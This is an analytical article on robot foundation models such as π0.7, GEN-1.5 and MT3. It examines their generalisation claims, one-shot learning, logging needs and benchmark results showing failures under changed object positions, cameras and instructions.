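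Physical Intelligence also searched its training data at length for the source of the robot's skill. It found two recordings in which one of its robots closed an air fryer in a home. It also found data recorded with a different kind of arm in DROID, an open collection of robot recordings. The company says these episodes look quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID video the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the potato task.

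So the data contained all the main stages of the job, but the company found no recording of the whole job, and the bottle recording came from another robot. Given these episodes, π0.7 did not work out how to use an air fryer from nothing, but how much it relied on them is unknown because nobody retrained it without them. The search may also have missed closer examples, since Ai and colleagues acknowledge that related skills may be in the data under other labels or as incidental parts of other tasks.

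### Unfamiliar rooms and reversed habits

Ai and colleagues tested how well the robots followed instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. They prepared 14 scenarios, each with a sequence of three to six instructions, such as tidying items away, opening furniture or cleaning up a spill. They scored the share of all instructions that the robot followed correctly. π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6, with what they describe as a high success rate.

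Because this measure counts each instruction separately, it will be higher than the share of scenarios completed without an error. For example, a robot that followed 90% of instructions would complete a six-instruction scenario without an error about 53% of the time (0.9^6), if the errors were independent.

The team also varied the wording of the requests. All the models could follow plain ones such as "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 was better at indirect ones, such as a request for the object one would use to eat soup or for the fruit on the largest plate. Goal images improved its results further, which suggests that some of the understanding came from the image model.

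A robot can also appear to follow instructions while ignoring them. If every recording with a dirty table shows dishes going into one bin and rubbish into another, a policy can succeed from the camera images alone. Ai and colleagues therefore asked the robot to do the reverse, putting seven dishes and utensils in the rubbish bin and five pieces of rubbish in the bin for dishes. In a second test, the robot had to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, although the company had only collected data for the opposite direction. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models on both tasks, but it depended on the goal images to succeed in the microwave task.

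These tests are better evidence of flexibility than the air fryer task, because the developers knew which habit their data contained and tested whether the robot could go against it. They are narrower, though, since the robot had practised every part of the job (opening doors, gripping plates) and only the order or destination changed. They also count throwing crockery away as a success if the robot was told to do it, so they don't measure whether it would question a mistaken instruction.

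### Folding shirts on a robot with no folding data

Physical Intelligence collected most of its laundry data on a small, light two-armed robot. It then tested π0.7 on folding shirts with a pair of UR5e arms. These arms are longer and much heavier, have less precise grippers, and stand at the sides of the table. The training data included other tasks on these arms but no laundry.

Simpler tasks had already shown that the difference between robots matters. All three of the company's recent models could set a table on a robot that had contributed no data on the task, when several other kinds of robot had. When the data for packing a bag into a backpack came only from the large UR5e pair, π0.5 did badly on the small robot, while π0.6 and π0.7 still did well. The hardest of these tests was moving the task of putting shirts into a grocery bag from the small two-armed robot to a single UR5e, and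 π0.7 was clearly the best at it. The small robot held the bag open with one arm and filled it with the other. The single UR5e was tall enough to lower the shirts in from above, and π0.7 did so without having seen this done.

For shirt folding, Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice across its robots. They knew the task from the small robot, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts with no warm-up. The shirt began flat on the table, and success required all six points, one for each of three folds aligned to within five inches and up to three for the final result.

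| | Average progress | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert teleoperators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with goal images | 85.6% | 80% |

The similar success rates are impressive, but the study was small. The team must have counted or averaged the attempts in some way other than scoring each of the 30 as a success or failure, because 24 successes would give 80.0% and 25 would give 83.3%, not 80.6%. With 24 successes out of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The comparison therefore shows that neither the policy nor the experts were far ahead, but it cannot show that they are equally good.

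It is also weak evidence of how π0.7 compares with a person folding a shirt by hand. The experts were steering a heavy, awkward machine, and they might have improved considerably with an hour of practice. That awkwardness makes the result useful to a factory. If skills transfer this way, a company can record demonstrations on cheap, light robots and use those demonstrations for industrial arms that are slow and expensive to teach directly.

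π0.7 also folded differently from its teachers. On the small robot, people often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 came down vertically, which suits the position of those arms. This counts against the idea that it replayed a stored folding movement. A plausible explanation is that it took the sequence of folds from the laundry data and the way of gripping from other tasks on the UR5e, but Ai and colleagues did not test where either came from.

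### Recombination or recall

Physical Intelligence calls these results early signs of "compositional generalization", the ability to combine known skills in ways that are not in the training data. The Decoder questions whether the model combines skills or retrieves a very similar example and adjusts it slightly. Researchers have debated the same issue for years with language models, whose training data may contain the test questions.

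Ai and colleagues concede that their dataset is too large for them to be certain which tasks are new. They argue that this kind of generalisation is essentially recombining familiar parts, and that it makes little difference to someone who wants a job done whether a skill is new or a new combination of old ones.

A buyer who wants a robot for more than one particular job needs to predict which other jobs it can do. If the model needs a close example of the whole task, its success depends on a dataset that the buyer can't inspect. If it needs only examples of the separate parts, the buyer can test those first, such as opening a drawer and holding a potato. If the robot can do each part, the buyer can expect the combination to work reasonably often.

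The coached air fryer test is weak evidence on this point, because the coach did much of the combining by breaking the task into steps and putting them in order. π0.7 had to carry out each step on an unfamiliar appliance, but it did not finish the task when it had to organise the steps alone. In later autonomous runs, it used an order it had learned from the coach. The shirt folding is stronger evidence, because nobody divided that task into steps for the new robot, and the known folding data came from a machine that had to move differently.

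One experiment comes close to testing whether π0.7 recombines skills it has learned or recalls similar examples from its training data. Ai and colleagues trained one version of the model without the 20% of its data that covered the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. On short tasks that were not in the training data, removing the varied data reduced performance substantially, while the version without a random 20% did much better. Variety therefore mattered more than quantity. This fits recombination, since varied tasks supply more parts to combine, but it also fits recall, since a more varied collection is more likely to contain something close to the test task. Removing the varied data took away both the parts and the close matches, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

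A developer could test whether π0.7 relies on recall or recombination by retraining it without any recording of a robot or person using an air fryer or a similar drawer appliance, then repeating the air fryer test with the same instructions. A second model, retrained with the same number of unrelated recordings removed instead, would show how much of any decline was due to having less data. A sharp drop only in the first model would point to recall. If both models did about equally well, recombination would be the better explanation, because the first would have managed without the close examples. The developer could then remove less similar recordings in stages to find out how much similarity the model needs.

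The backbone and the image model would still have been trained on web data about air fryers, but that data mostly covers how they look and what they are for. A tester could largely remove that advantage by building a new appliance with an unusual opening mechanism and keeping pictures of it private. Retraining large models is expensive, but Ai and colleagues already trained eight separate models for their laundry comparisons.

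Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that once a model starts remixing skills, its abilities grow "more than linearly with the amount of data". The experiment with the missing 20% compares two ways of making the dataset smaller, so it cannot test this claim. A test would require training the model on datasets of several sizes and measuring its success on the same new tasks each time.

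### Reliability and independent testing

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at tasks from its training data, and in 60 to 80% of attempts at new tasks or familiar tasks on a new robot. A household that gave it five unfamiliar tasks a day could therefore expect one or two to fail. A kitchen has fewer of the safeguards that make failures tolerable in Amazon's warehouses. The scoring for the air fryer task also doesn't distinguish harmless failures from those that cause damage, such as knocking a glass off the counter.

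Physical Intelligence ran all of these evaluations itself, choosing the tasks, writing the scoring rules and comparing π0.7 mostly with its own earlier models. To remove one obvious way of inflating the results, it kept recordings of robots working on their own in the generalisation tests out of the training data. Clubic and Exame both note that outsiders have no common method for checking the figures, and no outside group appears to have published a test of π0.7.

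Physical Intelligence gave outside firms access to its latest models in October 2026. According to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), customers upload data, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and control their robots over the network, although some early users had connection problems. Customers collect demonstrations rather than rely on coaching alone, then train the model, test it on the robot and use its failures to decide what to demonstrate next. Almond, a robot maker in San Francisco, spent four days on this process to get a model that smooths the edges of spacers for its own robots.

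## Learning a new task from a single demonstration

Ideally, a customer would show the robot a job once and have it start immediately, rather than spend days on demonstrations and training, as Almond did. A large model from the company Generalist AI can do this for some short tasks, and so can a simpler method from Imperial College London that stores demonstrations and replays the closest one. Neither changes any of the robot's parameters to learn a new task.

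### From an hour of data to a few seconds

Generalist AI trains its models mainly on recordings of people wearing small sensing devices as they work. GEN-1, which the company announced in April 2026, learned from more than half a million hours of such data. It still needed about an hour of robot data and some fine-tuning for each new job. After this training, the company reports an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for its previous model. These figures match the averages for the three tasks it reports separately: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. According to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), the company acknowledged that some jobs would need a success rate above 99%.

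GEN-1.5 followed in August 2026 and can attempt a task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes how a person performs the task with a pair of handheld grippers, which record sensor data and movements. Software then places the recording in the model's context window, the input the model can use at any one time. The window holds 30 seconds, so an eight-second demonstration leaves 22 seconds for the robot's recent observations. The model uses both to compute the robot's movements, at 100 commands per second.

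This is called in-context learning, and language models do something similar. If the input contains a question with its answer and then a second question, the model continues the pattern by answering the second one. Generalist did not train GEN-1.5 specifically to learn this way, and the training recordings were continuous, with no jump from a demonstration to a different scene. The company is unsure why the method works. One possible explanation it suggests is that physical work is repetitive, so a model trained on it may learn to detect a cycle and continue it.

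### What the success rate covers

Generalist tested ten short tasks. Chip.pl's *Rewolucja w robotyce?* (2026) names six of them: opening a jar, taking money out of a wallet, stacking cups, sweeping, opening a book and unzipping a pencil case. With one demonstration in its context window, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on about 50 demonstrations per task, or five minutes of data, raised this to 83%. The company describes skills learned from a single demonstration as more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

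The text of the announcement doesn't give the number of trials, the success rate for each task, the rules for counting a success or the size of the model. It gives a standard deviation of 10 points without specifying whether this is the variation between tasks or between repeated tests. The number of trials matters because chance alone would leave the 59% uncertain by about ten points in either direction with ten trials per task, and by about three with a hundred.

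The text also omits how often the robot succeeded without a demonstration. A model that has learned from people tidying their homes might put a block in a bowl because both are on the table. Generalist found that models fine-tuned to place one block in one bowl sometimes sorted several blocks by colour. A fair test would repeat each task without a demonstration, and again with a demonstration of a different task.

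Another company, Skild AI, has published a similar comparison for its S1 model, which takes a video of a person as its prompt. *Skild AI launches S1* (van Weelie, 2026) reports a score of 66% on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 9% for an equivalent policy that received only a written instruction. The 66% is not comparable with Generalist's 59% because, according to The Rundown AI, S1's score is averaged over the steps of each task and includes human interventions to help the robot recover. Skild AI also trained its model to learn from context. It has not published a paper.

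The tasks in these tests are new only in a limited sense. Generalist says that it did not deliberately add the ten tasks to the training data, but this leaves open how many jars and zips were already in the recordings from homes. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, points out that a few seconds of demonstration cannot teach a robot how to grasp or control an object and can only show it what to do now. Generalist similarly compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

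In the best-known example, a robot used a banana to sweep a block into a bowl. Its model had been fine-tuned on five minutes of sweeping with a brush, so the example is evidence of flexibility after retraining but provides little evidence about learning from one demonstration.

### Storing and replaying demonstrations

In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, a peer-reviewed study in *Science Robotics*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) taught one robot arm 1,000 tasks with one demonstration each. Recording the demonstrations took 17 hours. Earlier systems that learned many tasks used an average of 175 to 250 demonstrations per task.

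The method, MT3, divides a task into two phases. In the alignment phase, the gripper moves to a suitable starting position relative to the object, and any path that avoids obstacles will do. In the interaction phase, the arm does the actual work, such as pushing in a plug, and the exact movement matters. For each request, the system goes through five steps:

1. It uses the written request to find all stored demonstrations of the same skill on the same type of object, such as "open bottle".
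2. A depth camera records the scene, and software separates the object from its background.
3. A neural network compares the object's shape and position with those in the stored demonstrations, and the software selects the closest match.
4. A pose estimator computes the shift and rotation *T*_δ that would carry the demonstrated object onto the new one. The starting position of the gripper is then *T*_test = *T*_δ *T*_demo, where *T*_demo is its starting position in the demonstration.
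5. The arm moves there and repeats the recorded movement without using the camera again.

Unlike the programmed arm with a camera, MT3 can match a new object to a demonstrated one that is only similar in shape, and it then treats the new object as if it were the demonstrated one.

Dreczkowski and colleagues tested each task twice, with 5 to 20 other objects in the scene. The arm succeeded in 78.25% of trials on the tasks it had been taught and in 68% on 100 tasks with unfamiliar objects. The unfamiliar objects were new examples of known types, such as another kettle, so the result does not show that the arm could handle a new type of object. With 200 trials, the true success rate for unfamiliar objects could be from about 61% to 74%. The two sets of tasks also involved different mixes of skills, so the ten-point gap does not measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

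About two thirds of the failures on taught tasks came from selecting the wrong demonstration, outlining the object badly or estimating its pose incorrectly. For example, the pose estimator sometimes failed to detect a kettle's small spout and turned the grasp by 180 degrees. In most of the other failures, the object sat differently in the gripper than it had in the demonstration.

### Why the split saves data

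Suppose a mug can stand in 50 places on a table and face 12 directions, which gives 600 arrangements. A policy that learns the whole task from camera images sees one arrangement per demonstration and must learn how the movement changes for the others. With only a few demonstrations, it tends to memorise them. MT3 calculates the change in movement geometrically from an estimate of the mug's pose, so one recorded movement can work for all 600 arrangements if the estimate is accurate enough.

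In a controlled comparison on 20 tasks, MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than every alternative did with 50. One alternative, which used separate learned policies for the two phases, generally did better than a single learned policy of the same design, so the split helped even without stored movements or a pose estimator.

The saving depends on earlier training, because the system had already learned from other data to outline objects and estimate their poses. Similarly, GEN-1.5 needs only seconds of demonstration because it has been trained for more than eight months. MT3 also cannot combine two demonstrations into an intermediate movement. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect a single learned policy to outperform MT3 given enough data, because such a policy can use patterns that many tasks share.

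### A marker in a cup, then a pen in a mug

*On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation* (Di Palo and Johns, 2023), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, explains that the robot uses retrieval to determine what to do with an object, alignment to determine where to do it, and replay to determine how. A simple task illustrates what each method carries over to a new object. Neither group has published results for this exact change of objects, so the outcomes below are predictions based on the two designs.

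Suppose the arm already holds a marker, since MT3 treats picking it up as a separate task. In the demonstration, the marker's tip starts 3 centimetres above the rim of a 10-centimetre-tall cup, the arm lowers it by 6 centimetres, and the gripper opens. The new mug is 12 centimetres tall and stands 20 centimetres further to the right. MT3 shifts the gripper's starting position by the same distance and repeats the descent. If the software has lined up the bases of the cup and mug, the tip starts 1 centimetre above the mug's rim, and the marker still goes in.

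If the new pen also extends 2 centimetres further below the gripper, its tip would have to start 1 centimetre below the top of the mug. Unless the motion planner allows for the extra length, the pen may hit the rim on the way to that position. Sideways errors matter less. A pen 1 centimetre thick can be 3 centimetres off centre and still fall into an opening 8 centimetres wide, but it can be only half a centimetre off centre if the opening is 2 centimetres wide. If someone bumps the mug during the descent, the arm continues to where the mug was.

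*Task-Critical Part Alignment Improves Imitation of Object Interactions* (Hadjivelichkov, Ægidius and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that addresses part of this problem. The software finds the part of the target closest to the held tool in the demonstration, here the rim, and aligns only that part. Together with better filtering of false matches, this improved success by 13.8% across seven kinds of task, though shiny objects caused more mismatches. This approach should solve the problem of the taller mug but not the longer pen.

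Hardware that tolerates error can also help. In Touch with Science's *An octopus-like robot arm can miss its mark* (2026) describes an arm at Delft University of Technology with a soft tip that curls around objects. After one demonstration, the arm stacked two cups in 19 of 20 trials, although a camera used tags attached to the cups to locate them.

GEN-1.5 receives new images throughout the attempt, so it doesn't have to repeat the 6-centimetre descent. It could lift a longer pen higher, follow a mug that moves, or pick up a pen it has dropped. Generalist reports that prompted skills can work on objects of new sizes and in new positions, and that the robot can recover from some mistakes.

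Its greater weakness is that it has to infer the goal. A recording of a marker going into a cup also fits "put the object on the left into the cup" and "clear the table". If a spoon lies beside the new pen, the robot might pick up the spoon instead, or put both in the mug. A second demonstration with different objects could rule out some of these readings, but two 12-second recordings would leave only six seconds of the window for current observations. MT3 avoids this problem because the user names the skill and the object in a written request.

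### New behaviour from a frozen model

A robot can behave differently in the same scene because its model's parameters changed or because it received different input, such as a new instruction or demonstration. Fine-tuning changes the parameters. When GEN-1.5 works from a single demonstration, the parameters stay fixed and only the input changes. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* makes the same distinction and doesn't count the single-demonstration method as persistent learning.

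A demonstration stops affecting the model once it is removed from the context window. The effects of retraining last until someone restores the old parameters, and they can change how the robot performs other tasks. Even a small change to the parameters can have a large effect. Ten rounds of adjustment changed GEN-1.5's parameters by less than 0.15%, yet the fine-tuned models' success rate was 24 percentage points higher than that of the model given one demonstration.

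Generalist's operators give a robot a new task by dragging a demonstration into the window on a screen, which doesn't change the model's files. Coaching π0.7 with spoken instructions doesn't change its files either. A supervisor who compares the files before and after a shift would therefore detect retraining but miss a new demonstration. In some cases GEN-1.5 can even copy a person whose bare hands are visible to the robot's cameras, so someone working nearby might prompt it by accident.

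With MT3, the library of demonstrations also needs supervision, because a new demonstration can affect an old task even though adding a task requires no retraining. When Dreczkowski and colleagues spread a fixed number of demonstrations over more objects, success on taught tasks fell. They attribute this to the software sometimes choosing a demonstration with a different object in a similar position over one with the same object in a very different position. Teaching a robot to handle a new mug could therefore change how it handles an old one.

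### What a log must contain

If a frozen model does one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday, its version number cannot explain the difference. To reconstruct what GEN-1.5 did, an investigator would need:

- the exact model version, the control software and its settings;
- the complete demonstration, including images and movements, with a record of who added it, when, and in what order if there were several;
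- all other input from the 30 seconds before the movement in question, including camera images, joint positions and instructions, with precise times;
- any random numbers the model used, since some models, such as π0.7, start from random values;
- the commands the model produced and the arm's measured movements, to distinguish a bad command from a slipping gripper.

The log needs to include the demonstration recording itself, not just its file name, because someone may later replace or delete the file. With the full log, an investigator can run the model again and check that it produces the same commands. They can then remove the demonstration or substitute another and see whether the model still produces the harmful movement. This works only for one short series of movements at a time, because if the arm had moved differently, its cameras would then have recorded images that aren't in the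 log.

MT3 needs a much smaller log: the software version, the library at the time, the request, the depth image, the selected demonstration, the estimated shift *T*_δ and the arm's measured movements. Even before the arm moves, a person can overlay the two recorded shapes and see that the software has aligned a kettle the wrong way round. For GEN-1.5, rerunning the model can show which input changed the movement, but the investigator still has to guess what goal the model inferred from that input.

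## Controlled tests of what robots fail to generalise to

A video of a robot loading an air fryer doesn't show which small change would have made it fail, so researchers repeat a task many times and alter one thing, usually in simulation, where they can easily run thousands of attempts. Several VLAs complete more than 95% of the tasks in LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for such models, yet some of them fail every attempt once the objects on the table have changed places.

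### LIBERO and its altered versions

LIBERO is a 2023 set of simulated household tasks for one robot arm. Developers usually fine-tune and test their models on four groups of ten tasks, called suites. In the Spatial suite, the arm moves a bowl from various places to a plate, and in the Object suite, it puts various groceries in a basket. The Goal suite has one scene with ten instructions, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps.

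The test uses the same tasks as training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects and background also stay the same, and only the starting positions shift slightly. A policy could therefore score well by learning one fixed movement per task. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues tested π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from 2024, under five kinds of change, giving each model 50 attempts at every task. The table averages their results over the four suites.

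| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| Colour, texture or size of objects | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Background | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Positions of objects | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| The task itself | 0% | 0% | 1% |

In the position test, objects swap positions while the instruction stays the same. In the task test, the instruction typically names a different object in the same scene.

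An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks, as the 21% for π0.5 does. In the Object suite after the change, π0.5 put the barbecue sauce in the basket every time and the butter about half the time, but it failed every attempt with seven of the ten products.

Zhou and colleagues also watched what the arm did when it failed. They told it to put the salad dressing in the basket, then replaced the dressing with a can of soup, and the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm closed its gripper on air where the bottle usually stood. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". This last result explains why rewording the instruction did so little harm, since the policy hardly used it. The largest fall in any suite was eight percentage points, which contradicts the paper's introduction, where the models are described as very sensitive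 to paraphrases.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, several of them versions of OpenVLA, under seven kinds of change. The last column of the table shows the average fall across all ten.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | 97% | |
| Camera position or angle | 16% | 60% | 62 points |
| Starting pose of the arm | 7% | 37% | 60 points |
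| Blur and other image noise | 79% | 77% | 40 points |
| Layout of objects | 70% | 77% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 80% | 86% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 61% | 82% | 25 points |
| Background | 79% | 92% | 23 points |

Some of the camera changes were large, although Fei and colleagues call their changes modest. They moved the camera up to twice as far away or swung it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. A person who knocks a camera on a factory floor would usually shift it by less. Adding a second camera on the wrist helped, because it moves with the arm and always shows the object from close by. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a wrist camera, succeeded in 60% of attempts under camera changes, compared with 17% for a version without one.

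π0 scored 0% in the first table when objects moved but 70% in the second when the layout changed. The two tests have similar names and very different content. Some of the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus only add irrelevant objects, which several models ignored successfully, and the rest shift the target without exchanging it for another object. When Fei and colleagues looked at the shifted targets separately, success fell much further.

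Another test combined changes in pairs, using OpenVLA-OFT and 2,000 trials for each condition. If one change leaves 80% of the successes and another leaves 70%, both together would leave 56% if their effects were independent. Success rates under paired changes were consistently lower than this calculation predicts. A company that tests new lighting and a new camera position separately will therefore tend to overestimate how well its robot performs when both change at once, as in a move to another building.

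### Choosing the wrong object

A robot may fail because it reached for the wrong object, or because it reached for the right one and fumbled. These failures need different remedies, since more grasping practice won't help a robot that reaches for the orange instead of the mug. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) describes a test in which a simulated arm faces an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker, and receives an instruction such as "grasp the mug". The movement is much the same for every object, so the instruction mainly determines where the arm should go. The simulator places each object at random within its own region of the table, and the regions grow in stages until every object can be anywhere. The smallest regions, 4 by 6 centimetres, are about as restrictive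 as those in the LIBERO benchmark.

Emukpere and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train simulated experts that received the exact position of every object, and recorded up to 100,000 of the experts' successful grasps. They used these recordings to train π0.5 and SmolVLA, which is about an eighth the size of π0.5, and tested each model on 100 attempts per setting.

| Region for each object | Model | Holds the named object at the end | Grasps any object | Ends within 5 cm of the named object |
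|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 cm | SmolVLA | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 × 12 cm | SmolVLA | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| 12 × 16 cm | SmolVLA | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| 12 × 16 cm | π0.5 | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| Whole table, 35 × 50 cm | SmolVLA | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Whole table, 35 × 50 cm | π0.5 | 6% | 15% | 16% |

When each object had its own medium or large region of the table, SmolVLA nearly always reached the named object but often failed to grip it. The word "mug" was enough to send the arm to roughly the right place. Once objects could be anywhere, the arm rarely ended near the named object.

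Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies can still grasp but no longer connect the instruction to the object. The results for the whole table only partly support this, because the rate of grasping any object also fell to between 12% and 15%. With one object on the table, and so no choice to make, SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of attempts. Adding a second object reduced this to 2%. The policies have trouble both with grasping and with connecting the instruction to the object, and the test with random placement can't cleanly separate the two problems.

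In another experiment, which tests this much better, they went back to the smallest regions and trained SmolVLA with each object appearing in only three of the five. They then tested each object in the two regions where it had never appeared, so the model had seen every object and every region, but not these combinations. Success fell from 44% to 0%, and the share of attempts that ended near the named object fell from 100% to 2%. The arm still grasped something in 31% of attempts.

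If the arm had ignored the instruction and gone to one of the five objects at random, it would have ended near the right one about 20% of the time. It did so only about 2% of the time. Most likely, the instruction did affect the movement, but "mug" sent the arm to the places where mugs had stood in training instead of to the mug itself. A household robot with this flaw might correctly fetch the salt from beside the stove for months, then bring whatever was there after someone moved the salt.

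With random placement over the whole table, ten times as much recorded data did not clearly improve either model's success rate. SmolVLA's went from 2% to 1% and π0.5's from 4% to 6%, changes small enough to be due to chance. The π0.5 results may understate what that model can do, because the researchers trained only the part that produces movements.

### Why training allows a policy to ignore the instruction

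In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with the instruction hidden. On three LIBERO suites where the task can be inferred from the scene, these models did almost as well as ones that received the instruction. They scored 90.2% against 97.8% on Spatial, 99.6% against 98.8% on Object, and 86.0% against 92.0% on Long. On Goal, the model without instructions scored 9.8% and the normal one 97.4%. The Goal suite has ten tasks in one scene, so 9.8% is about what a policy would score by choosing one of the ten at random.

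The same thing can happen in real data collection when every recording of a scene shows the same task, as in the earlier example of the dirty table and the two bins. Lian and colleagues express the consequence as an inequality:

*I*(ℓ; *a* | *v*) ≤ *H*(ℓ | *v*).

Here *H*(ℓ | *v*) is the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ once the scene *v* is known. *I*(ℓ; *a* | *v*) measures how strongly the instruction and the action *a* depend on each other, beyond what the scene explains. If every scene with a mug and a tray comes with "put the mug on the tray", the uncertainty is zero. The instruction can't improve the prediction of the action, so behavioural cloning doesn't train the policy to use it. If half the recordings of that scene are labelled "empty the mug" instead, the uncertainty is one bit, and a policy that ignores the instruction will be wrong about half the time.

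Training on varied data reduces the problem but does not remove it. On two large collections of recordings from real robots, a model that received no instructions reached a training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for one that did. Lian and colleagues call these errors comparable, but the first is about 60% higher, so the instructions did help. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates the scenes in those recordings, the model without instructions almost always failed.

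Recording several tasks in each scene does not by itself solve the problem. The Goal suite is recorded this way, and all three models that Zhou and colleagues tested had trained on it, yet they scored 0% there when given an instruction for something new. A policy must distinguish ten sentences to perform ten tasks, but it can do so by treating each sentence as a label for one movement. Following an eleventh sentence requires connecting its words to what they refer to.

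### Handling the right object badly

Robots also fail after they have found the right object. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks that mostly take the form "put the carrot on the plate". They replaced the carrot or the plate with things absent from the robot training data, reworded the instructions and added clutter. For each attempt, the software recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object (which the paper calls correct intention), whether it grasped the object, and whether it completed the task. Each model attempted all 24 arrangements of each task three times.

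| Model | Approached the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, trained on one robot dataset | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| π0, fine-tuned from the released model | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

The first four are VLAs. Octo, an older design without a full vision-language model, more often failed to approach the right object. This suggests that knowledge from web images and text helps a robot find objects much more than it helps it grip them. Both versions of π0 were trained on BridgeV2, a public dataset for this robot. The released version was also trained on Physical Intelligence's much larger collection and did worse, so extra data from other robots does not always help.

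The gap between approaching the right object and completing the task was already wide on ordinary tasks, although Fang and colleagues attribute it to unfamiliar conditions. On the ordinary tasks, the fine-tuned π0 approached the right object in 99% of attempts and completed the task in 47.6%. It did no worse when the object to pick up was unfamiliar, completing 49.3%. All the models tended to grasp a Coke can more reliably than a carrot, even though carrots appear often in BridgeV2 and Coke cans don't appear at all, so an object's shape can matter more than its familiarity.

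An unfamiliar destination lowered the same model's completion rate more, to 24.4%. Some of that drop is unsurprising, since a carrot may roll off a wheel more easily than off a plate. But in some cases, changing only the destination also altered the rate of grasping the same object by up to 40 percentage points, although the arm picks the object up before the destination matters. With a programmed arm, an engineer can replace the tray without affecting the grasp, but these policies use one network to compute both the grasp and the placement, so a change to either can disturb the other.

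In some tests, the models again chose the wrong object. Most still went for the carrot when asked for "rabbit's favorite vegetable", but when Fang and colleagues added a toy rabbit and an aubergine to the table, the fine-tuned π0 often moved the wrong object. An orange placed beside a carton of orange juice misled all the models. PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, showed considerable understanding of the same scenes before it was trained on robot data, so some of that understanding was either lost or no longer guided the robot's movements.

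### New devices with familiar controls

A person who has never used a microwave model can still find its door handle and press its buttons. Designers rely on this when they make controls look and work alike on different devices. An object's affordances are the features that allow a certain action, such as a knob that can be turned. A robot generalises over affordances if it can operate a familiar kind of control on an object it has never seen.

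Carrots and cans are a poor test of whether a robot can handle unfamiliar objects, because it can pick up most small objects in much the same way. Fortier, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox*, therefore designed a physical kit that other laboratories can make with a 3D printer. Its buttons, switches, knobs and other controls fit together into many different boxes. A tester can train a robot on one box and then rearrange the same controls into another. If the robot could press a button on the first box but can't on the second, an unfamiliar button can't be the reason.

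Fortier and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, conclude from their experiments that this ability is a major weakness of current robot models. A newly assembled box is also close to the purpose-built appliance that a fair test of π0.7 would need. The kit can't show whether a robot would recognise a new kind of control, since all the boxes use the same kinds. And a button on a printed box needs little force, unlike the stiff latch of an oven door.

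### What cameras cannot measure

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus change how things look, where they are or what the instruction says. Neither makes an object heavier, more slippery or softer, so a model can do well on both and still grip a soft object, such as a paper cup, hard enough to crush it.

To hold an object of mass *m* between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

*N* = *mg* / 2μ,

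where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is lower for slippery surfaces. Suppose a paper cup with a lid weighs 10 grams empty and 310 grams full, and buckles when the fingers press with 5 newtons. If μ is 0.5, the empty cup needs about 0.1 newtons and the full one about 3. A grip of 4 newtons is safe for both. If the full cup is wet and μ falls to 0.2, it needs 7.6 newtons, and no grip from the sides will lift it without crushing it. The robot would have to support it from below. A camera image of the closed cup shows neither its weight nor, in most cases, the film of water.

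People settle this by touch. They squeeze a little, and if they feel the cup begin to slip, they squeeze harder or change their hold within a fraction of a second. The policies in the picking study by Emukpere and colleagues received two camera images and 15 numbers giving seven joint angles, seven joint speeds and the opening of the gripper, but no measurement of force. The gripper's fingers also tend to hide the point of contact from the camera.

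A robot can infer some information about force indirectly. A gripper that closes further than expected is probably squeezing something soft, and an arm that lags behind its commands is probably lifting something heavy. QT-Opt learned to grip again after an object slipped, using little more than its camera. This worked because the objects fell back into a bin and the arm didn't have to react quickly. On most of its robots, π0.7 carries out 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of movement before it switches to a new series of movements, and an object that slips free falls 44 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. Catching a slip in time requires a sensor in the fingers and a fast control loop that doesn't wait for the next images.

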